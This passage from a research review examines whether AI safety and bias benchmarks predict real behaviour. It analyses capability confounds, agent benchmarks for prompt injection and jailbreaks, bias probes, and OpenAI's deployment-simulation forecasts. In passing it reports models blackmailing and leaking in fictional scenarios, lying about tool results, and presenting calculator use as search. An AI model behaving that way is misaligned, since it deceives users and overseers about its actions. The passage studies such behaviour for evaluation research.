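With 26 models, high and low correlations are hard to tell apart. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be nearly as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

The correlation also doesn't show why the two scores move together. The benchmark might measure capability rather than safety. Developers with the money to train large models might also spend more on safety. Or the benchmark might measure a real safety property that improves with capability. In that case, Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should work on problems that training larger models won't solve.

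Adjusting a safety score for capability can hide part of the danger. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help to design a weapon, which GPT-2 can't do. Li and colleagues note preliminary reports from several agent benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. An adjusted score suits a developer checking whether a new training method made a model safer than its capability would predict, but a customer deciding whether to use that model needs the unadjusted score.

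Later work on newer models broadly supports the finding and makes it more specific. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions. OR-Bench, for example, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

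BBQ matters most here because its accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model, according to the study. BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). When a passage doesn't say who is strong, a model may wrongly answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or because it fails to notice that the information is missing. A single accuracy score also combines two kinds of question whose correlations with capability had opposite signs in Ren and colleagues' older data: 0.77 for questions that the passage answers and −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

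The study acknowledges that it did not control for general ability, so its results don't show how strongly the bias benchmarks would correlate with each other if it had.

Persuasion tests may have the same weakness. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with human participants, in which larger models' persuasive advantage mostly disappeared after accounting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Two persuasion tests could then rank models similarly only because both reflect capability.

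### When incompetence changes the safety score

In correlations across models, capability is a property of each model as a whole. Capability can also affect the verdict on an individual response, because evaluators have to decide how to handle responses that make no sense.

A model's score on InjecAgent, the prompt injection test, can depend heavily on how invalid outputs are counted. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack on 32% of those. Its score would be 74% if every invalid output counted as safe, and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. Across 21 models, the share of valid outputs correlated at 0.55 with capability, so any rule for counting invalid outputs brings some capability into the safety score.

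Safety scores can also count incompetent replies as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,840 harmful prompts after fine-tuning them (training them further) on harmless datasets. Some models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, learned to reply with a single letter, even when asked for help with a crime. The judge, LlamaGuard, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

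The measured rate of harmful responses from the most accurate ARC-trained version of Qwen 3 4B was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. A developer who saw only those two numbers would conclude that training on science questions had made the model dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so a high value may mean the responses are incoherent.

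They also argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings by accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would, and then measure safety. Otherwise a method can look safe because it barely taught the model anything. Their tests of SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, include a good example. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics problems:

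| Version | Accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for lowest harm | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for highest accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The third version has the lowest harm rate, but it learned little mathematics and gave only about 12 fewer harmful responses out of 1,840 than the fourth, a difference of 1.2 standard errors. The fourth version is 18 points more accurate, and few developers who saw both columns would choose a different one. However, the results varied a lot between models and datasets, and all four models were small, so the results are more useful as a guide to running the comparison than as evidence about SafeLoRA in general.

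### An audit of agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* tests whether safety scores predict other behaviour once capability is known. This goes beyond showing that the scores correlate only weakly with capability, since a weakly correlated score may not predict anything.

The researchers ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers, on four agent benchmarks. Valid results were available for 21 models on R-Judge, 22 on InjecAgent, 19 on AgentHarm and only five on AgentDojo. Eighteen models had valid results on all of the first three. The researchers calculated each model's capability composite by averaging its standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, which they ran themselves under one protocol.

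They then collected three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks:

- success on 40 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated retail customers
- avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios
- refusing 50 forbidden requests from a collection called StrongREJECT, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks

To adjust for capability, the researchers calculated partial correlations from the models' ranks. The textbook formula is

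$$r_{sy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $y$ the outcome and $c$ the composite. If a safety score correlates at 0.50 with the outcome and 0.70 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.60 with the outcome, the partial correlation is only 0.14.

The first row of the next table gives the composite's correlation with each outcome. The other rows give the partial correlations of the safety scores, each calculated from 19 to 21 models.

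| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability composite, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

No safety score detectably improved on the composite in predicting task success. This doesn't count against the benchmarks, because serving customers well is not a safety outcome. The researchers included task success as a discriminant check, which tests whether a measure is unrelated to something it isn't supposed to measure. A safety score that strongly predicted customer service performance beyond MMLU and GPQA would probably be measuring some skill that those two tests miss.

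The study is too small to confirm that the safety scores pass this check. With 18 models, the smallest partial correlation it could detect with 80% power was about 0.62, and it would detect a true value of 0.4 only about a third of the time. Resampling whole developers gave an interval of −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm and task success, and −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent. These intervals are too wide to distinguish a useless predictor from a fairly good one. The results also can't establish that a safety score is independent of capability, since MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and measure little of a model's ability to plan or use tools.

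### AgentHarm and jailbreaks

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks is the only clear positive result in the table. The interval from resampling developers is wide (0.17 to 0.97) but stays above zero. When the researchers replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from a different judge, the correlation was 0.67. With each of the three jailbreaks alone, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.70.

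AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so we should expect their scores to agree. The researchers call this agreement convergent evidence, meaning that two tests of the same behaviour give similar results, and don't claim that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Capability was also an easy baseline to beat, because it hardly predicted resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). A harder test would be whether AgentHarm improves on an ordinary refusal benchmark such as HarmBench, which is easier to run because it doesn't need simulated tools.

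Missing data also weaken the result. Two models with jailbreak results had no valid AgentHarm score. With every possible pair of scores filled in for them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

The column on blackmail and leaks is harder to interpret because R-Judge's partial correlation there depends heavily on which of its sub-metrics is used. On the 18 shared models, it was 0.41 for specificity, 0.19 for balanced accuracy and −0.46 for recall, and none of these was statistically significant. An evaluator who tried all three and reported only one could have presented the relationship as either positive or negative.

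### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was 0.02. Early in the project, when the researchers had results for seven models, it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. A trade-off was plausible because a model cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks might also see danger in harmless records.

The choice of models alone could explain the difference. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. Similarly, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a capability benchmark, was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20.

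The larger group is still too small to rule out a relationship, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer was left out. The safest conclusion is that an individual model's rank depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B came first of 18 on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge specificity and second to last on InjecAgent, which is consistent with the low agreement among agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reported.

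### Similar capability, different safety

In July 2026 the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 41 from 12 developers, and repeated the blackmail and jailbreak tests. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and the correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. The repeat is not an independent replication, because the researchers planned it after seeing the first results and the larger group includes the original models.

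Capability scores left most of the variation in models' behaviour in these tests unexplained. Among three models with nearly the same composite score on MMLU and GPQA, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%. After adjusting for the number of developers, differences between them accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on this test and more than half on the jailbreak test. This doesn't show that any company's training caused the differences, because each developer contributed only a few models and the composite may miss abilities that matter for agents.

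## Do bias probes predict unequal treatment in realistic tasks?

A language model that links certain surnames with wealth may or may not favour those surnames when it ranks job applicants. Since 2020, researchers have compared narrow probes of such links with how models treat people in more realistic tasks, to test whether a sub-metric based on a probe predicts that treatment.

### Intrinsic probes and extrinsic measures

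An intrinsic probe measures a model's associations without giving it a practical task. The best-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), works on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, and the cosine between two embeddings measures how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. For a word $w$, a set of male words $A$ and a set of female words $B$, the association is

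$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If "engineer" has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its association is 0.2. WEAT averages this association over a set of career words, subtracts the average for a set of family words, and divides by the standard deviation of the associations across both sets. Other probes use sentences. For example, a researcher can give a model "accountant is" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

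An extrinsic measure compares how a system treats different groups in a task. If a hiring program rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, the gap is 10 percentage points. For a program that writes stories, the measure could be the share of stories about engineers in which the engineer is a man.

### Word associations and errors in applications

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared WEAT with errors in two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to, where the paper compared errors on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with errors on sentences that contradict them. The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where it compared errors across the groups being attacked.

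They made embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, then raised or lowered their bias by changing the training text or adjusting the finished embeddings. This gave them hundreds of trained systems with different levels of bias.

WEAT correlated moderately and positively with the error gap in coreference for word2vec, but not for fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall relationship with the error gaps. For the recall gap, this was because a positive correlation among the adjusted embeddings and a negative one among embeddings with changed training text cancelled out. In Spanish, none of the overall correlations were positive.

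Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to show the clearest link because the coreference test and WEAT use many of the same career words. They suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds word embeddings from fragments, so changing one word's embedding affects many others.

Their method may understate the link between WEAT scores and unequal treatment across unaltered models. They changed the bias using word lists built from WEAT's own lists, and an adjustment that targets a probe's words can change the score without changing much else.

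*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even when the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to a coreference gap of about 0.1 F1. A probe can therefore rank systems roughly correctly and still be wrong about which ones are unbiased.

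### Models that read words in context

WEAT was designed for embeddings that represent a word the same way in every sentence. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 models whose representation of a word depends on its context, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each probe and outcome, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion.

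The 24 correlations between two bias probes (CEAT, a version of WEAT, and a fill-in-the-blank test) and four outcomes ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged 0.01. A third probe, StereoSet, measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to their opposites. Its correlations with stereotyping in generated text ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

One reason was that the probes and outcomes measured different kinds of bias. CEAT originally used pleasant and unpleasant words, while three of the outcomes concerned toxic language. Cao and colleagues ran it again with toxic and non-toxic words. The table gives the average correlation over gender, race and religion, calculated from their results:

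| Outcome | CEAT, pleasant and unpleasant words | CEAT, toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| False alarms in hate speech detection | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 0.07 | −0.09 |

All three toxicity outcomes became easier to predict but sentiment did not, as would be expected if the mismatch had obscured a real relationship. Many of the new correlations were still not statistically significant, and those for generated text were based on only 12 models. Matching the racial groups in StereoSet to those in the outcomes helped less, raising one correlation from −0.18 to 0.08 and another from −0.08 to 0.19.

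Researchers can also match a probe too closely to the outcome it is meant to predict. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that one intrinsic measure of gender bias correlated strongly with several outcomes when calculated on the same dataset as the outcomes, but explained only 2.5% of the variance when calculated on a different one. If a probe works only on the outcome's own dataset, researchers still have to collect that dataset to use it.

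The probes themselves are unstable. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, 2021) put occupations and gendered words into short template sentences meant to carry no meaning of their own, so "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" should give the same results. When the researchers used the embedding of the whole sentence, the bias scores from these two templates had a slightly negative correlation across random sets of occupations. The embedding of the word alone gave steadier results.

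Delobelle and colleagues also trained five BERT-type models to predict people's occupations from their biographies, and measured the gap in accuracy between men and women. Some probes correlated strongly with this gap and others didn't. Delobelle and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the choice of templates and embeddings, and conclude that current probes do not correlate with unfair treatment in applications. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, because with so few, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant.

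*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that weak correlations are unsurprising because associations and fair performance can vary independently. For example, a model could link nursing with women and still identify a man as a nurse from a biography that describes his work on a hospital ward.

### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

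*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sentence-completion benchmark predicts gender bias in longer texts. The benchmark gives the model an occupation followed by "is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, short profiles of imaginary product users (personas), and exercises for people learning English. Each text was about a person in one of 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female.

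The first of three measures, neutrality, is the average size of the gap between male and female shares, regardless of which is larger. Skew is the average lead of men over women. Stereotype is the average lead of the gender that dominates the occupation in real life. If a model makes every character male, its neutrality score is 1 (the worst possible), its skew is 1 and its stereotype score is 0. If it always follows the stereotype, its neutrality score is 1, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 1.

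Seven models, all versions of Llama 2 or Flan-PaLM, had results on both the benchmark and the texts. These are the rank correlations between the two:

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The benchmark ranked Llama 2 13B as the least biased of the three Llama models on every measure, but on longer texts Llama 2 13B was the least biased in only three of the nine comparisons, the number expected by chance.

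Random variation in the texts probably isn't the main problem. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task, so the standard error of its skew is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The benchmark's wording made a larger difference, but averaging over ten wordings produced no clear correlation across occupations in the Llama models.

The realistic tasks also correlated weakly with each other. Across nine models, the rank correlations averaged 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. If the three tasks share a single tendency towards gender bias, a perfect measure of it would correlate with each task at only about 0.3, the square root of their mean correlation of 0.09. The benchmark's low average correlation of 0.12 with the tasks may therefore reflect how little the tasks have in common more than the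 quality of the benchmark. Lum and colleagues recommend testing bias in the specific setting where people will use the model.

### Tests on current models

The models in these studies are now mostly outdated, ranging from embeddings that predate ChatGPT to GPT-4. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) ran a similar test on eight recent models using Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. In the probe, each model divided 100 points between levels of university prestige or types of school for a person with a given surname. For the outcome, the models scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and only the surname changed.

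| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (score points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
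| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −0.03 |

Positive numbers mean the result favoured elite surnames. Gemini had the strongest association but essentially no decision gap, so its probe result would be poor evidence that it discriminates. For five of the eight models, the study ruled out an average gap larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

The correlation between the two gaps was 0.20, but this is weak evidence of a relationship. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and using the last column instead of the raw score points changes the correlation to −0.19. The published confidence intervals also imply that sampling error is large enough to explain all of the variation in decision gaps between models, so there may have been no real differences for a probe to predict.

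A probe's result can also depend on whether the model may decline to answer. When Abdullah X allowed models to decline, four of them, including GPT-5.4 Mini, did so every time. GPT-5.4 Mini would look unbiased on that version but strongly biased on the version that required an answer.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with traits such as "uneducated" when probed, and also showed significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations tested in a decision task. The bias was usually larger when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when it contained text written in one. Since real users are more likely to write in dialect than to say they speak it, a probe that names the dialect could overstate the bias they face.

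Probes can also miss bias. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, found that models countered stereotypes when the test was explicit but reproduced them on indirect tasks. For the same model and groups, the stereotype score differed by up to 0.43 between tasks. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, reports that bias in direct answers had a rank correlation of 0.61 with bias when the model reasoned step by step, but only 0.34 with bias in agent tasks. About 38% of the prompts with large bias in agent tasks had rarely led to violent content in direct answers. Because these correlations are across prompts, they measure how well a direct test finds risky prompts, but not how well it finds the most biased models.

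### Weak probes or weak tests?

Defenders of probes can argue that a low correlation may come from noisy outcomes, mismatched groups or a narrow range of models. Each explanation fits some of the evidence. Abdullah X measured decision gaps that were too noisy and too similar to predict. Cao and colleagues got better results when the probe and the outcome measured the same kind of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had trouble producing a wide range of bias in Spanish, where they found no positive overall correlations.

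Small samples make this worse. A correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant with 19 models, 0.71 with eight and 0.79 with seven. Most of these studies could easily have missed a moderately useful probe.

Noise and a narrow range shrink correlations, but correcting for them can't turn an average near zero into a strong relationship. If the probe and the outcomes in Lum and colleagues' study each had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for that would raise the average correlation from 0.12 to 0.24. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created a range of bias in English and still found no overall link for hate speech, and there was none in the later re-analysis with matched words.

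Some of the noise also comes from the probes. *Textual entailment is not a better bias metric than token probability* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compared probes based on word probabilities with probes that have the model judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across seven model families, scores from the two kinds were very weakly correlated. At most one can be a good general measure of bias, and evaluators don't know in advance which one will suit their task.

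The mismatch explanation has the best support, but it does little to justify using general-purpose probes. If a probe works only when its words, groups and type of bias match the application, evaluators need to know the application before they choose the probe, and by then they can often test the application directly.

### Would a probe add to an aggregate score?

These studies correlate a probe with an outcome, but they don't test its incremental validity, meaning whether it improves a prediction that already uses an aggregate score. As with category scores, a probe that correlates strongly with the outcome could be redundant with the aggregate, and even a weakly correlated probe could be useful if the aggregate is a poor predictor of unequal treatment. For example, suppose a probe correlates with the outcome at 0.30, while the aggregate correlates with the outcome at 0.10 and not at all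 with the probe. Adding the probe then raises the explained variance from 1% to 10%.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) comes closest to comparing bias probes with an aggregate score. It covers 24 reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Among the 13 models built for this purpose, the overall score on a standard benchmark, RewardBench, had no significant rank correlation with gender bias (0.18) or occupational bias (0.51). Across all 24, the overall score was related to racial and religious bias, but the link disappeared in comparisons between models built on the same base family. The overall score is therefore a poor substitute for the bias tests. The study didn't measure outcomes in actual use, so it can't show whether the overall score or the bias tests predict unequal treatment.

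To test whether a bias probe helps predict unequal treatment beyond what an aggregate score already predicts, researchers would need aggregate scores, probe results and outcomes on realistic tasks for the same models. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.30 with 80% power would take about 86 independent models, more than four times as many as Cao and colleagues had. BBQ would be a sensible first aggregate because developers already publish their scores on it, and Lum and colleagues' writing tasks could provide the outcomes.

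## Do pre-release tests predict misbehaviour in deployment better than past rates do?

Researchers studying bias mostly had to invent tasks to stand in for real use, but an AI developer can check its forecasts against records of real conversations. It can also use the rate at which its previous model misbehaved as a baseline. A pre-release test that predicts less accurately than this baseline may still find dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

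### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A benchmark's failure rate poorly predicts how often a model will fail in use, because the benchmark's designers decide how many prompts of each kind to include. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks defined in advance, 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail proportion, and about two thirds use single, isolated exchanges. To get expected rates in use, Yu and colleagues multiply each category's failure rate by its share of real requests, the same weighting used for Models A and B in the first section.

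Suppose a model fails on 1% of a rare kind of request, which makes up one request in a million, and on 0.1% of a common kind, which makes up one in a hundred. In a billion requests, it will fail 10 times on the rare kind (1% of 1,000) and 10,000 times on the common kind (0.1% of 10 million). The common kind produces 1,000 times as many failures despite its lower failure rate. The rare kind would still matter more if each of its failures did over 1,000 times as much damage.

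Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench and the mix of requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model failed to refuse 19% of requests for sexual content and 15% of those involving violence or extremism. Sexual requests were 7.5 times as common, however, so the expected rates are 1.15% and 0.12% of all requests. (The paper's summary table swaps the two refusal rates, so these figures come from its full results.)

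The weighting can't change how models rank within a category, because it multiplies all their failure rates by the same number. It also assumes that models fail on real requests as often as on the benchmark's prompts, which is doubtful if designers picked the prompts for their difficulty.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a method that needs no separate estimate of prevalence, because a random sample of real conversations already contains each kind of request in its usual proportion. The researchers work at OpenAI, and the method has five steps:

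1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any that matter to the list of tracked categories.
4. Have a judge label every response for each category, using fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
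5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the judge flags 25 of 100,000 replayed responses as hateful, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The main study's forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are kinds of behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In total, they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

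GPT-5 Thinking was the judge in the simulation and in the check after release, so any consistent mistakes it makes affect both the forecast and the outcome.

### The two comparisons

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasts. The first uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to those models' misbehaviour rates in deployment, both on a log scale, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast. These prompts cover only nine categories, all disallowed content. The second forecast is the past rate, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.

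They measure error as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

If the actual rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The table shows how often the simulation had the smaller error, with the categories split by how much their rates in use changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

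| Change in the rate | Simulation beat challenging prompts | Simulation beat the past rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 categories | 3 of 9 categories |
| 1.5 times or more | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 categories |

The simulation beat the past rate in 11 of 20 categories. But it had a slightly worse average log-loss than the past rate (p = 0.66), which was the stricter test Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. The simulation did better than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmed. They also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. With the original pre-release forecasts, neither comparison was significant.

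OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for the public, describes the simulation as a substantially better predictor than both alternatives for categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It does not report how the simulation compared with the past rate overall.

### Why the past rate is hard to beat

Using the past rate as a forecast is wrong only by the amount the rate changes, so no test can improve on it when the rate stays the same. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000, so the past rate was off by a factor of only 1.13. The simulation forecast 36.5, which was off by a factor of 1.74. Simulating GPT-5.2 also gave a rate of only 37.6, a third below the real one, so the simulation seems to undercount harassment whichever model is tested. A bias of this size matters little if a rate triples, but it makes the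 simulation less accurate than the past rate when the true change is 13%.

The researchers split the categories by how much their rates changed after release, so a developer can't know in advance which group a category will fall into. The split also guarantees that the past rate has an error below 1.5 in one group and at least 1.5 in the other. Even a useless forecast, made by multiplying each past rate by a random number, would show a similar pattern. It would almost always be less accurate than the past rate where little changed. Where a lot changed, it could be more accurate up to half the time, when the random number moved the rate in the right direction.

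The same contrast appears between releases. This table gives the average error (the geometric mean) for the nine disallowed-content categories with published rates for all three releases:

| New model | Categories that changed by 1.5 times or more | Simulation | Past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 of 9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The simulation predicted much better than past rates for GPT-5.1, which behaved quite differently from GPT-5, and clearly worse for GPT-5.2. Part of its advantage for GPT-5.1 comes from extremism, which rose about 18-fold from almost no cases. Without extremism, the errors for GPT-5.1 are 1.4 and 1.8.

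### What 20 categories can show

Winning 8 of 11 comparisons is compatible with a true success rate from 39% to 94%. Coin flips would produce at least 8 wins in 11 about one time in nine. The 4 of 4 result against challenging prompts is also weak evidence, since coin flips would produce it one time in 16.

The registered test uses all 20 categories, but three of them account for about four-fifths of the total difference in log-loss between the two forecasts, because a twofold error on a behaviour seen 200 times per 100,000 adds about 100 times as much log-loss as the same error on one seen twice. The simulation was far better on lying about tools. The past rate was far better on fabricated facts and on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. If only fabricated facts were left out, the simulation would have done better on average.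 The test therefore doesn't show that the two forecasts are equally good.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a log scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is weak evidence that the simulation predicts better than past rates do, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the past rate, and the median error is about 1.5 for each.

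Those rates also allow a rough check of whether the simulation adds information beyond the past rate. The past rate alone explains 76% of the variance in GPT-5.4's log rates, and adding the simulation raises this to 80%. With only 20 categories, the gain is not statistically significant (p is about 0.08).

The evidence is stronger on whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did in 7. The past rate can't predict a direction because using it as the forecast assumes no change. But rates often rise or fall together in a release, so these 13 cases provide less evidence than 13 independent ones would.

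Saturation explains three of the challenging prompts' six mistakes. All the models passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not detect any of the three large changes in that category. GPT-5.4 also passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 11.4. The prompts can also give false alarms. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the pass rate on hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

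Separate rates are also more informative here than a total. The 20 rates add up to about 1,206 flags per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 1,444 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 20% (a response with two problems counts twice). Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. The simulation forecast 198 and 23, respectively. A developer who had simulated only the total would have expected 1,222 flags, almost no change from GPT-5.2, and would have missed both shifts.

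### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced its real rates, but some were far off, which means that the simulated environment differed from the real one. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, a difference of a factor of 21. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the suspected main cause, a difference in how they ran the model, so later forecasts may be better.

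Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors. These changes also affect the past rate, which depends on the weeks a developer chooses to measure. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

Outside researchers usually have neither past rates nor private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of private ones, the average forecast error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts were still right about which of two models was better in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing, and may be the best available to outsiders.

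### Failures too rare to sample

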